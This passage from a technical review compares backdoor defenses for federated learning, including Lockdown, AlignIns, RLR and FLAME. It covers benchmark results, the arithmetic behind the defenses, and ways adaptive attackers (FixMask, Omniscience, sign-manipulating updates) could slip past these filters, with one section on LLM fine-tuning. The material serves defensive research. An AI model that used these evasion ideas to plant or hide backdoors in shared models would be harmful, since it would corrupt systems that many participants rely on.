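Without any attack, Lockdown's accuracy was one point below FedAvg's on IID data and 3.4 points below on non-IID data. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the final vote, which removes more benign parameters when clients' masks differ. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, which makes clients' data differ even more, Lockdown under attack had an ASR of 7.7% and an accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 84.3% accuracy for FedAvg.

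Attackers who poisoned less of their data were slightly harder to stop in the non-IID tests. Lockdown's ASR was 7.6% when they poisoned 5% of their images and 3.3% when they poisoned 80%. Huang and colleagues explain that heavily poisoned data lead to masks that differ more from the honest ones, which makes the malicious parameters easier to remove. The 5% attack was also less dangerous, with an ASR of only 17.3% against FedAvg.

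Results on other datasets, again with non-IID data, were mostly similar:

| Dataset | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, Lockdown | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 15.6% | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 96.5% | 3.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

The exception is Fashion-MNIST, where Krum held the ASR to 1.7%, though with an accuracy of only 75.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, every model was so inaccurate that the result is a poor guide to how well Lockdown would protect a useful model.

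### More attackers and other attacks

Huang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients in steps to 40% and plotted the results. At 40%, Lockdown's ASR was at least 30 points lower than FedAvg's, and its accuracy was at most five points lower. RLR reduced the ASR by at most ten points, and Krum no longer reduced it at all. If FedAvg's ASR was close to 100%, a 30-point reduction would still leave Lockdown's at about 70%, although Huang and colleagues describe it as consistently low.

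Part of the difficulty is that attackers' votes count toward the threshold. With four attackers and a threshold of 20 votes, a parameter that all the attackers hold survives only if at least 16 of the 36 honest clients also hold it. With 16 attackers, it needs only four of the 24 honest clients. A higher threshold would help but would remove more of the honest clients' parameters, and the server usually doesn't know how many attackers there are. Huang and colleagues recommend a threshold of half the clients, assuming that attackers are a small minority.

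Lockdown also resisted other attacks that weren't designed for it. Under DBA, the ASR was 2.5% with IID data and 2.0% with non-IID data. An attack whose trigger is a faint wave pattern across the image reached 4.6% and 2.0%. Neurotoxin reached 2.6% and 1.8%, even though Huang and colleagues let its attackers see the server's updates, which Lockdown normally hides in part. Neurotoxin avoids the coordinates that honest clients change most, so its attackers' masks are easier to tell apart from honest ones.

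Lockdown doesn't limit the size of updates, so Huang and colleagues added clipping to defend against attackers who scale theirs up. With clipping, they report an ASR of 3.2% when attackers multiplied their updates by five. However, they give the same figures for IID and non-IID data, including a clean accuracy of 89.9%. In their other non-IID tests on CIFAR-10 with the same Dirichlet parameter, Lockdown's clean accuracy never exceeded 87.0% at its default settings, so the non-IID row is probably a copy of the IID one. If so, the result of the scaling attack on non-IID data is unknown.

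The results also vary between runs that should be the same. In the non-IID setting, FedAvg's ASR is 86.4% in the main comparison but 70.3% in a test of Lockdown with its sparsity set to zero, which Huang and colleagues say is equivalent to FedAvg. Lockdown's own ASR with IID data is 7.1% in most tables but 1.4% in one that apparently uses the same settings. Differences of a few points between Lockdown, RLR and Krum are therefore not very informative, but the accuracy gaps on non-IID data are too large for this variation to explain.

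### How much to keep and how much to swap

Lockdown resists backdoors well only when its masks leave out a large part of the network. When the masks kept 80% of the parameters, the ASR was 61.1% with IID data and 52.6% with non-IID data, so the defense did little. When they kept half, the ASR fell to 10.9% and 14.1%. When they kept a tenth, it fell to about 3% in both settings, but accuracy was one or two points lower than when they kept a quarter. Huang and colleagues give the default sparsity as 0.25 in one place and 0.75 in another, but the number of remaining parameters confirms that the masks kept a quarter.

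Swapping parameters during training matters just as much. The next table shows results for different values of α₀, the initial share of each layer's parameters that a client swaps per round.

| α₀ | ASR, IID | Clean accuracy, IID | ASR, non-IID | Clean accuracy, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4% | 90.5% | 85.3% | 88.5% |
| 0.00001 | 5.2% | 90.5% | 8.5% | 87.4% |
| 0.0001 (default) | 7.1% | 90.1% | 3.4% | 86.1% |
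| 0.001 | 3.7% | 88.1% | 2.1% | 84.9% |
| 0.01 | 3.5% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 87.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% |

If no client swaps any parameters, all the masks stay identical and the vote can't separate attackers' parameters from honest ones. Surprisingly little swapping is enough. At the default setting, the shares αₜ add up to about 1% of the network over 200 rounds, so a client can replace at most about 66,000 of the 1.64 million parameters in its mask, or 4%. At the next lower setting, the limit is 0.4%, yet the ASR still fell below 10%.

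This suggests that attackers who follow the rules put an essential part of the backdoor into the few parameters they add during training. When clients added random parameters instead of those with the largest gradients, the ASR rose from 1.4% to 13.0% with IID data and from 2.2% to 17.2% with non-IID data, which supports this explanation. Attackers who use gradients choose parameters that are useful for the backdoor, which honest clients have little reason to choose.

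Huang and colleagues also found a filter in the last convolutional layer of a trained network that contributed the most to the label "horse", the attacker's target. The filter's large weights appeared in an attacker's mask but not in an honest client's mask, and the vote removed them.

### Attackers who don't follow the mask rules

All of this depends on malicious clients choosing their masks honestly. BadNets attackers do, because they control only their data. Huang and colleagues suggest that secure hardware on each device could force clients to run the intended program. Without it, an attacker who controls its own training can report any mask, and most research on federated backdoors assumes such an attacker.

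The Lockdown paper tests two adaptive attacks. In FixMask, the attackers keep the starting mask throughout training. They need no knowledge of other clients, since every client receives the same mask at the start. In Omniscience, the attackers know which parameters will survive the vote and store the backdoor only in those parameters.

| Attack and setting | ASR, IID | Clean accuracy, IID | ASR, non-IID | Clean accuracy, non-IID |
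|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMask, default Lockdown | 63.5% | 89.9% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| FixMask, α₀ = 0.1 | 3.5% | 88.5% | 4.6% | 85.7% |
| FixMask, α₀ = 0.1 and different starting masks | 5.8% | 88.5% | 3.7% | 86.9% |
| Omniscience, default Lockdown | 44.7% | 89.3% | 86.3% | 86.8% |

FixMask reached almost the same ASR as BadNets did against undefended FedAvg (66.1% and 86.4%). With its default settings, Lockdown therefore gave hardly any protection against an attacker who did not swap parameters.

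This happens because clients swap few parameters. The vote removes a parameter from the shared starting mask only if at least 21 of the 40 clients drop it. If each client can drop at most 4% of that mask, the vote can remove at most 40 × 4% / 21, or about 8% of it. At least 92% of the mask survives, so attackers who keep the starting mask can store almost the entire backdoor in parameters that the vote will keep.

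Raising α₀ to 0.1 solves this problem. Clients can then swap up to 10% of the network's parameters in the first round, equal to 40% of a mask, so the starting mask is soon a poor predictor of which parameters will survive. FixMask's ASR fell to 3.5% and 4.6%.

Raising α₀ helps Lockdown resist frozen masks but lowers its clean accuracy. In the tests with BadNets, raising it from the default to 0.1 reduced clean accuracy from 90.1% to 87.0% on IID data and from 86.1% to 83.7% on non-IID data. That puts Lockdown four to five points below FedAvg, instead of one to three.

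Huang and colleagues also propose giving each client a different starting mask as a separate remedy, but they tested this only together with the higher α₀. The combination did slightly worse than the higher α₀ alone on IID data and slightly better on non-IID data, so there is no evidence that different starting masks would be enough on their own.

Lockdown has no defense against Omniscience, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. How well that attack works on non-IID data is uncertain, because its reported results are identical to FixMask's on all three measures, including the 13.1% of triggered images that received their true label. One of the two sets of results is probably a copying error, since two different attacks are unlikely to match exactly and these two were almost 19 points apart on IID data. Even if the Omniscience results are the wrong ones, the attack's ASR of 44.7% on IID data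 shows that it works.

Huang and colleagues consider Omniscience unrealistic because it requires either a leak from the server or access to other clients' masks. The server also sends each client only part of the model, which makes the surviving parameters harder to infer. But an estimate might be enough for an attacker. Malicious clients with some clean data could use that data to estimate which parameters honest clients hold, especially if all clients have similar data. The VEM attack on Federated Rank Learning relied on comparable estimates.

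Huang and colleagues didn't test an attacker with this kind of partial knowledge, and they tested Omniscience only against the default α₀. More swapping makes honest masks differ more, which could make the estimates less accurate but also partly unnecessary, since an attacker may need only enough surviving parameters to hold a backdoor. Huang and colleagues left further adaptive attacks to future work and warned that some could break Lockdown if attackers control their own training and know the defense.

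## AlignIns and rejecting clients that disagree with the majority

Lockdown's vote removes parameters from the finished model, but every client, including the malicious ones, stays in training to the end. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) proposed AlignIns, in which the server uses a sign vote to decide which clients to leave out of a round. AlignIns drops a client's whole update, whereas LASA, by the same researchers, filters individual layers.

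Xu and colleagues argue that earlier defenses miss differences between malicious and honest updates, both in overall direction and in finer detail. AlignIns gives each update two scores, one for direction and one for detail.

### A cosine score and a sign score

The cosine score measures whether client i's update Δᵢ points the same way as the current shared model w:

ωᵢ = ⟨Δᵢ, w⟩ / (‖Δᵢ‖ · ‖w‖)

It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

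For the sign score, the server first takes a majority vote on every coordinate j, in which each client has one vote:

p[j] = sgn(Σₖ sgn(Δₖ[j]))

It then looks only at the 30% of coordinates where client i's own values are largest. If Tᵢ is that set, the sign score is the share of it on which the client agrees with the majority:

ρᵢ = (number of j in Tᵢ with sgn(Δᵢ[j]) = p[j]) / (size of Tᵢ)

As in LASA, the server measures each score's distance z from the clients' median in standard deviations σ. It discards an update if z is above a limit λ_c for the cosine score or λ_s for the sign score, so an update can be discarded for agreeing with the majority too much as well as too little. The server then clips the remaining updates to their median length τ and averages them.

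Unlike LASA's purity test, the sign score can detect an update with every sign reversed, because the reversal turns most of the client's agreements with the majority into disagreements. With many clients, AlignIns also takes less computation than FedSECA, because the server compares each update with two references instead of with every other update. The server still needs access to individual updates, so AlignIns doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

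### Five clients and four important coordinates

Suppose the same four coordinates make up the top 30% of every client's update. Client 4 is the bird photographer and client 5 is an attacker. The table shows the signs the clients send and an assumed cosine score for each client.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sign score | z, signs | Cosine score | z, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | + | + | + | + | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
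| Client 2 | + | + | + | − | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Client 3 | + | + | − | + | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Client 4, bird photographer | + | − | − | + | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.32 |
| Client 5, attacker | − | − | + | − | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Majority | + | + | + | + | | | | |

If both limits are 1, the attacker fails the sign check. The photographer barely passes the sign check but fails the cosine check, so the server discards both updates. Client 1 agrees with the majority everywhere but comes as close to failing the sign check as the photographer does. If the three remaining updates have lengths of 4, 5 and 8, the server shrinks the longest to 5 and averages them.

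Loosening both limits equally doesn't separate the photographer from the attacker. With both limits at 2, the server keeps the attacker and still rejects the photographer. With both at 2.5, it keeps everyone. A limit of 2.5 for the cosine and 1.5 for signs would separate the two clients correctly, but the server has no way to identify those limits.

### Why the limits remove honest clients

Because the limits are relative to the spread of the scores, a narrower spread makes the test stricter. Even if every client is honest and their scores are almost identical, some will be the furthest from the median. For any set of scores that are not all equal,

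(1/n) · Σᵢ zᵢ² = 1 + (mean − median)² / σ²

Here σ is calculated by dividing by n, the number of clients. The right side is always at least 1, so at least one client has a z of 1 or more. With a limit of 1, each test therefore rejects at least one client in every round, except in the rare case where every client has a z of exactly 1.

In a large group of honest clients whose scores follow a bell curve, the losses would be as follows, assuming that the two scores are independent:

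| Both limits | Rejected by one given test | Rejected by at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 25% |
| 2 | 5% | 9% |

A higher limit would reject fewer honest clients. As in LASA, however, it might miss a large group of attackers, because their scores raise σ. If the attackers all have the same score and the honest clients barely differ, the attackers' z is about 3.3 when they make up 10% of the clients, but about 2.04 when they make up 40%. Differences among the honest clients lower the attackers' z further.

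A later experiment found losses of about this size. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted AlignIns to a network in which participants fine-tune language models and exchange updates with their neighbors, without a server. Each participant has three neighbors and judges four updates, including its own. With no shared model, it uses its own update as the reference for the cosine score. In the first round, before any backdoor had spread, the filter rejected between 47.6% and 59.5% of honest updates. The rate stayed in that range even when the group grew from four updates to 16.

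The experiment differs from ordinary federated learning in more than one way, so its false rejection rate may not be exactly the same there. But the bell-curve estimate of 53% doesn't depend on the number of clients, which suggests that relative limits cause much of the loss.

With IID data, losing half of the honest clients is tolerable because the average of the remaining updates still points in the right direction, although its variance doubles. With non-IID data, the server may reject the same unusual clients round after round, so that the model never learns patterns that appear only in their data.

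Rejecting honest clients can also help the attackers who remain. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and the server rejects eight of the 16 honest ones. If all four attackers pass, their share of the average rises from 20% to 33%. If only one passes, it falls to 11%. The filter therefore reduces the attackers' influence only if it rejects them at a higher rate than it rejects honest clients.

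### Results against backdoors

Xu and colleagues report that AlignIns was more robust than the best existing defenses on both IID and non-IID data. One of their measures is robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. Huang and colleagues also measured robust accuracy for Lockdown.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* overstates AlignIns's advantage over RLR, reporting a lead of 49.74 percentage points in average robust accuracy. That figure uses an average of 35.93% for RLR, which is identical to the average for undefended FedAvg and is probably a copying error. RLR's individual results average about 75.3%, compared with about 85.7% for AlignIns, so the lead is roughly 10.4 points.

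A ten-point lead is still substantial, but better protection against the backdoor may not explain all of it. A model that misclassifies more ordinary images will usually misclassify more triggered ones too, and RLR lowered clean accuracy in nearly every test described so far.

AlignIns also did better than RLR in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), which compares both with its own defense, FedDAB, on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-9. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR over three settings of each attack.

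| Defense | ASR, BadNets | ASR, DBA |
|---|---|---|
| RLR | 30.50–64.91% | 54.13–62.96% |
| RFA (geometric median) | 36.41–45.60% | 5.31–34.51% |
| MultiKrum | 2.82–10.50% | 2.24–12.54% |
| FoolsGold | 2.90–3.18% | 6.44–8.42% |
| AlignIns | 2.68–8.44% | 2.83–6.73% |
| FedDAB | 2.56–4.17% | 2.91–3.44% |

AlignIns kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 9% throughout the test. This result is more convincing than those its designers reported, because they were not involved in the test. But MultiKrum, a much older rule, did about as well in the easier settings and only slightly worse in the hardest ones, and FoolsGold was steadier than AlignIns under BadNets. Inspecting signs therefore has a clear advantage over RLR but only a modest one over the better distance and similarity rules.

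RLR also did much worse here than in the earlier retest on Fashion-MNIST, which used IID data and a small network.

### What a backdoor can hide from the two scores

The sign score is more sensitive to small changes than a comparison of whole updates. Suppose an attacker's update matches an honest one except at 1% of coordinates, and these are among the attacker's largest values. They then make up 3.3% of the coordinates the server checks. If every altered sign conflicts with the majority, the sign score falls by 0.033. If the update would otherwise have the median score, a limit of 1 rejects it when σ is below 0.033. When honest clients' data differ, σ may well be larger, in which case the attacker passes.

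The cosine score would add little in this case. Suppose an honest update has a cosine of 0.05 with the model, and the attacker adds a change a tenth as long that is perpendicular to both the update and the model. The cosine falls only to about 0.0498.

Attackers also take part in the vote that the server uses to judge them. With 16 honest clients and four attackers, the attackers agree with the majority on 77% of the coordinates where honest clients vote at random, while an honest client agrees on only 50%. If these coordinates make up a tenth of those the server checks, the attackers' sign score is about 0.027 higher than an honest client's, other things being equal. AlignIns also rejects unusually high scores, so the increase can expose them. But a single score doesn't show where a client agrees, so extra agreement on some coordinates can cancel out disagreement on others.

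Neither score changes when an attacker multiplies its whole update by ten, so protection against scaling depends on the final clipping step. As long as honest clients are a majority of those who pass, the median length τ can't exceed the length of the longest honest update among them. If s clients pass, each can change the average by at most τ/s.

Xu and colleagues analyze theoretically how robust the method is and how its errors propagate through training. As with SparseFed's certified radius, a limit on the size of these errors does not rule out a backdoor.

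Attackers can also adapt to defenses that inspect signs. SignGuard, LASA's strongest competitor, resisted most earlier attacks because those attacks disturbed the overall statistics of update signs. *Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning* (2025) introduced ScaleSign, an attack designed to defeat SignGuard and most defenses based on cosine similarity or distance.

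ScaleSign lowers a model's accuracy but does not plant a backdoor. An update that passes SignGuard could still fail AlignIns, which compares signs position by position. To pass AlignIns, an attacker would have to predict the majority's sign on the largest coordinates of its own update. This is easier when clients have similar data, but honest scores also vary least then, which makes the filter strictest. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger.

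### Dropping a client or dropping a coordinate

In the example with five clients, the bird photographer agreed with the majority on coordinates 1 and 4. AlignIns discards those values along with the two that conflicted. FedSECA's last step would keep them, since Benjamin and colleagues average only the values that match the elected sign. It would still drop coordinates 2 and 3, so the model wouldn't learn what makes the photographer's data unusual, but it would learn from the rest of the photographer's images.

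The attacker benefits from the same leniency. On coordinate 3, the four honest clients split two to two, and the attacker's vote decided the majority. A rule that gives each client an equal vote and rejects values one coordinate at a time would keep the attacker's value there and discard two honest ones. AlignIns rejects the whole update, which also removes the attacker's values on coordinates where the vote could not have caught them. This is the main security argument for judging whole clients instead of single coordinates, since backdoors can be stored where honest clients disagree.

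A mistake also does more damage when the server judges whole clients. Accepting a malicious client lets every coordinate of its update into the average, limited only by clipping, and rejecting an honest client discards its entire update. If a few hospitals with different patients each hold a large share of the data, the server could end up ignoring an entire hospital. With thousands of phones that hold similar data, the other phones can usually make up for a rejected one.

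## Comparisons with other backdoor defenses

Most of the results for the seven schemes come from their own designers, who also chose the attacks and configured the competing rules. Since 2025, other groups have tested RLR, Lockdown and AlignIns against backdoors. SparseFed, LASA, FedSECA and Federated Rank Learning (FRL) don't appear in those comparisons.

### BackFed's shared test conditions

*BackFed* is a software package that runs many attacks and defenses under the same conditions. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round. Ten of the 100 are malicious and attack whenever the server picks them. About a third of rounds therefore have no attacker, and about 6% have three or more. On FEMNIST, the server picks 30 of 3,550 clients, each of which holds one person's handwritten characters.

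The attackers control their own training but don't know the server's rule, so none of the attacks adapts to the defense. They put the trigger on 20 of every 64 training images. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without attackers. The CIFAR-10 clients' data are non-IID, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

The tests include a fixed pattern, DBA, and three attacks with less conventional triggers. The edge-case attack uses rare but real images as triggers, A3FL optimizes a small patch, and IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger.

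*BackFed* reports the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest ASR in any round, and how long the backdoor lasts after the attack ends. The table gives the 30-round averages on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Fixed pattern | DBA | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
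| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| RFA (geometric median) | 81.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| MultiKrum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
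| RLR | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

RLR is the only one of the seven schemes in the benchmark. It looks strong in this table and was the only rule here that lowered IBA's ASR at all, but ASR against it peaked at 100% under all five attacks. RLR therefore failed every time by the standard of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who count a backdoor as successful if it works well for even one round.

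RLR also had very low clean accuracy. When *BackFed* trained models from scratch without attackers, FedAvg reached 74.8%, the trimmed mean 70.8%, Krum 68.2%, the median 54.1% and RLR 27.9%. These figures are probably for CIFAR-10, since FedAvg's is close to the 74.0% the CIFAR-10 model reached before the attacks. A model this inaccurate may give most images the same few labels. Its ASR would then be very high if the attacker's label is one of them and very low otherwise, whether or not the model contains a backdoor. The models under attack started from FedAvg's trained parameters, so they may have been more accurate than those trained from scratch, but large swings in ASR would fit this explanation.

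*BackFed* found that IBA's trigger already succeeded up to 60% of the time on the CIFAR-10 model before any malicious client had sent an update. RLR's 60.8% ASR against IBA may therefore be close to what the trigger achieves without a backdoor. An aggregation rule cannot remove that part of the ASR by keeping malicious updates out.

Several defenses did worse than FedAvg during the attack, but their backdoors faded sooner afterward. The fixed-pattern backdoor lasted 263 rounds under FedAvg and only 20 under the trimmed mean. Which defense looks better depends on whether an operator is more worried about a continuing attack or about a backdoor that persists after the attacker leaves.

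The results also changed when the malicious clients attacked in a single round with scaled updates. Krum's ASR on CIFAR-10 was then 75.8%, compared with 0.8% for the trimmed mean and 0.0% for RLR and clipping. *BackFed* explains that Krum chose one of the scaled updates because they were far from the honest ones but close to each other. On FEMNIST, Krum's ASR was 0.2% against the fixed pattern but 96.5% against the edge-case attack, while RLR's was below 1% against both.

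### Other groups' results for RLR, Lockdown and AlignIns

Three papers that propose new defenses use these schemes as baselines. *FedBAP* and *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) tested RLR, and *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues) tested Lockdown and AlignIns. Researchers with their own defense have less reason to tune its competitors, so these comparisons are less neutral than *BackFed*'s.

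The next table compares the results with FedAvg's in the same test. LP is the attack on backdoor-critical layers, and CBA is Tan and colleagues' name for their trigger attack. The rows come from different setups, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. *BackFed*'s clean accuracy comes from its runs without attackers.

| Study | Scheme | Data and split | Attackers | Attack | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, scheme | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, scheme |
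|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackFed* | RLR | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 10% | Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 11.3% | 74.8% | 27.9% |
| *FedBAP* | RLR | CIFAR-10, mildly non-IID | 10% | BadNets | 97.9% | 70.3% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| *FedBAP* | RLR | CIFAR-10, mildly non-IID | 10% | LP | 91.3% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| *FedBAP* | RLR | CIFAR-10, mildly non-IID | 10% | A3FL | 100% | 97.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
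| *FedBAP* | RLR | CIFAR-100, mildly non-IID | 10% | BadNets | 98.5% | 93.0% | 59.4% | 46.5% |
| Obioma and colleagues | RLR | CIFAR-10, IID | 10% | BadNets | 94.4% | 2.2% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| Obioma and colleagues | RLR | CIFAR-10, IID | 10% | IBA | 93.8% | 4.6% | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Lockdown | Digits, four image sources | – | CBA | 99.4% | 32.1% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | AlignIns | Digits, four image sources | – | CBA | 99.4% | 62.3% | 82.0% | 58.0% |

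The studies differ on whether RLR stops even BadNets on CIFAR-10, but in all of them it lowers accuracy, usually most where the backdoor failed. In tests by Obioma and colleagues, RLR's ASR was below 0.5% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but accuracy under attack dropped from 62.8% to 44.4% and from 45.4% to 32.7%, respectively. A higher threshold, which makes the server reverse more steps, would produce this pattern. *FedBAP*'s result on CIFAR-100 doesn't fit, since RLR lowered accuracy by 13 points there without stopping the backdoor.

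RLR weakened the A3FL attack in *BackFed* but not in *FedBAP*, and a programming error may explain part of this conflict. *BackFed* found that the attack's published code allows triggers with values that no valid image could contain, and that the attack is significantly weaker without this error. If *FedBAP* used the published code, it tested RLR against a stronger attack than is possible in practice.

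### When the same digit looks different

The low accuracy of Lockdown and AlignIns in the table has a different cause. Tan and colleagues studied domain skew, in which clients have images of the same classes in different styles. Their Digits dataset combines handwritten digits from MNIST and USPS, photographed house numbers from SVHN, and synthetic digits. The results differ greatly between sources.

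| Images | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, Lockdown | ASR, Lockdown | Clean accuracy, AlignIns | ASR, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 75.4% | 4.3% | 90.5% | 24.1% |
| USPS | 96.5% | 65.6% | 6.0% | 84.4% | 43.4% |
| Synthetic | 44.6% | 22.9% | 46.3% | 22.4% | 84.9% |
| SVHN | 89.1% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 34.8% | 96.7% |

Both defenses did better on handwritten digits than on the rest. The two handwritten sources look alike, so their clients probably agree with each other and outvote or outnumber the others. With AlignIns, accuracy on house numbers dropped from 89.1% to 34.8%, which suggests that the server often rejected clients with house-number data. These clients are like the bird photographer, except that they hold whole categories of ordinary data.

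MMA, another defense in the comparison, had about the same average ASR as Lockdown (33.4%) but a much higher clean accuracy (79.2%). That much protection was therefore possible without losing as much accuracy as Lockdown did.

Tan and colleagues' own defense, DoBlock, avoids the problem by never combining the clients' classifiers. Clients share only a small module that adjusts the style of images, and each keeps its classifier private. The average ASR was 0.7% and accuracy was 90.2%. A client with very little data would gain less, since it has to learn the classes from its own examples.

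### FLAME, FLTrust and DeepSight

FLAME, FLTrust and DeepSight are among the defenses most often compared. FLAME groups clients by the angles between their updates and drops those outside the main cluster. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and adds random noise to the model to mask any small malicious changes that remain. Like AlignIns, it evaluates each update as a whole. An attacker whose update points in nearly the same direction as the honest ones can stay in the main cluster.

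FLTrust needs a small set of clean data on the server. The server trains on this data to produce a reference update Δ₀ and gives client i the trust score tᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)). It then rescales every update to the length of Δ₀, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling up its update, and averages the updates, weighted by trust score. Suppose three honest clients have cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 and an attacker has 0.3. The honest client with the negative cosine gets no weight, while the attacker gets 0.3/1.2, or 25%, the same as in a plain average of four clients. A backdoored update that also improves the main task can still get a positive trust score.

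DeepSight estimates what kind of data each client trained on. It measures how much each output of the network changed and how the client's predictions differ from the shared model's, then clusters clients that seem to have similar training data. A client that trained mostly on images with the attacker's label may stand out. The method should work less well when the attacker poisons only a small part of its data. *BackFed* says the clustering step uses HDBSCAN, a density-based method, while Obioma and colleagues say it uses spectral clustering.

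Published results for these defenses vary even more than RLR's. The next table also uses a test from *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a study of distributed backdoors. All four studies trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten of 100 clients per round, and the attackers all used one complete, fixed trigger.

| Study | Split | Malicious clients | FLAME | FLTrust | DeepSight | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
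| *BackFed* | Dirichlet 0.5 | 10 | 84.2% | – | 68.2% | 12.2% |
| *FedBAP* | Mildly non-IID | 10 | 93.4% | 88.6% | – | 56.1% |
| Obioma and colleagues | IID | 10 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 45.3% | 88.4% |
| Lian and colleagues | Dirichlet 0.5 | 4 | 27.7% | 20.6% | – | 9.4% |

FLAME's ASR ranges from 12.5% to 93.4% across these papers, and MultiKrum did badly in the study where FLAME did best. Results from any one paper could therefore be misleading about both defenses.

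In the *BackFed* rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the selected clients were malicious. Only 4.1% of the clients that FLAME rejected were malicious, so it did worse than rejecting clients at random. These rejections raised the attackers' share of the average, which probably explains why the ASR was higher with FLAME than with FedAvg. In the test by Lian and colleagues, FLAME rejected about 78% of malicious updates. The attackers in that test made six passes over their data per round while honest clients made two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to recognize.

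The gap between the results in *BackFed* and those of Obioma and colleagues is harder to explain. The data split alone does not explain it, because FLAME also held Neurotoxin to 11.8% in Obioma and colleagues' test with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. MultiKrum had an advantage in *BackFed* because the server was given the number of malicious updates in each round.

Detection also varies by dataset. In *BackFed*, DeepSight caught 10.4% of the malicious updates with a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST.

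FLTrust's performance depends on how well the server's clean data represent the clients' data. In Tan and colleagues' test on mixed digits, it reduced accuracy to 11.9%, compared with 82.0% for undefended FedAvg. Its ASR was 100%, but the model was too inaccurate to be useful even without a backdoor.

### Voting on models and on predictions

In CrowdGuard, clients vote on one another's models rather than on signs or masks. According to *FedBAP*, it uses client feedback, examines how neurons in the hidden layers behave, and repeatedly prunes the set of models to remove poisoned ones. This could expose a backdoor that changes only 1% of the coordinates, if the change noticeably alters how the network responds to data. But honest clients usually have no images with the trigger, and malicious clients can submit false judgements. Letting clients inspect each other's models also creates a privacy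 risk. Lian and colleagues write that the resources CrowdGuard needs include trusted execution, which means running code in a protected part of a device's hardware.

FLCert has several models vote on each prediction. In its simplest form, the server divides the clients into separate groups and trains one model per group. Each model predicts a label for an image, and FLCert outputs the label with the most votes.

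This provides a guarantee, because a malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. Suppose 100 clients form 20 groups of five, and without attackers 16 models would vote for "stop sign" and four for "speed limit". Five malicious clients can switch at most five votes, which would make the result 11 to 9 and leave the prediction unchanged. The guarantee also holds for images containing a trigger, whatever it looks like. It is therefore more useful against backdoors than SparseFed's certified radius or LASA's bound, which limit how far the model or update moves rather than what the model predicts.

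The guarantee disappears quickly as the number of attackers grows. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server forms the groups at random, about 68% of the groups contain at least one attacker, which is consistent with FLCert's collapse in Gong and colleagues' test with the same share of attackers. Each model also learns from only five clients, which lowers accuracy even without an attack, and a device using the system must run 20 models instead of one. Like FLCert, CARVY-FL derives a guarantee from several models that vote on each prediction.

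### Attackers, triggers and what a test measures

DBA is one of the standard attacks in defense papers, and researchers usually describe it as stronger and stealthier than an attack with a single trigger. Lian and colleagues found that the comparison behind this claim was unfair. The original study compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, to one attacker with the whole trigger, so the four attackers sent four times as many malicious updates.

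Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. They compared one attacker using the full trigger, four attackers each using the full trigger, and four attackers each using one piece. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Some of these tests used 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning.

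A defense can therefore look better against DBA than it would if the same attackers didn't split the trigger. Lian and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with all three of the filters they tested:

| Defense | ASR, four attackers with the full trigger | ASR, four attackers with one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
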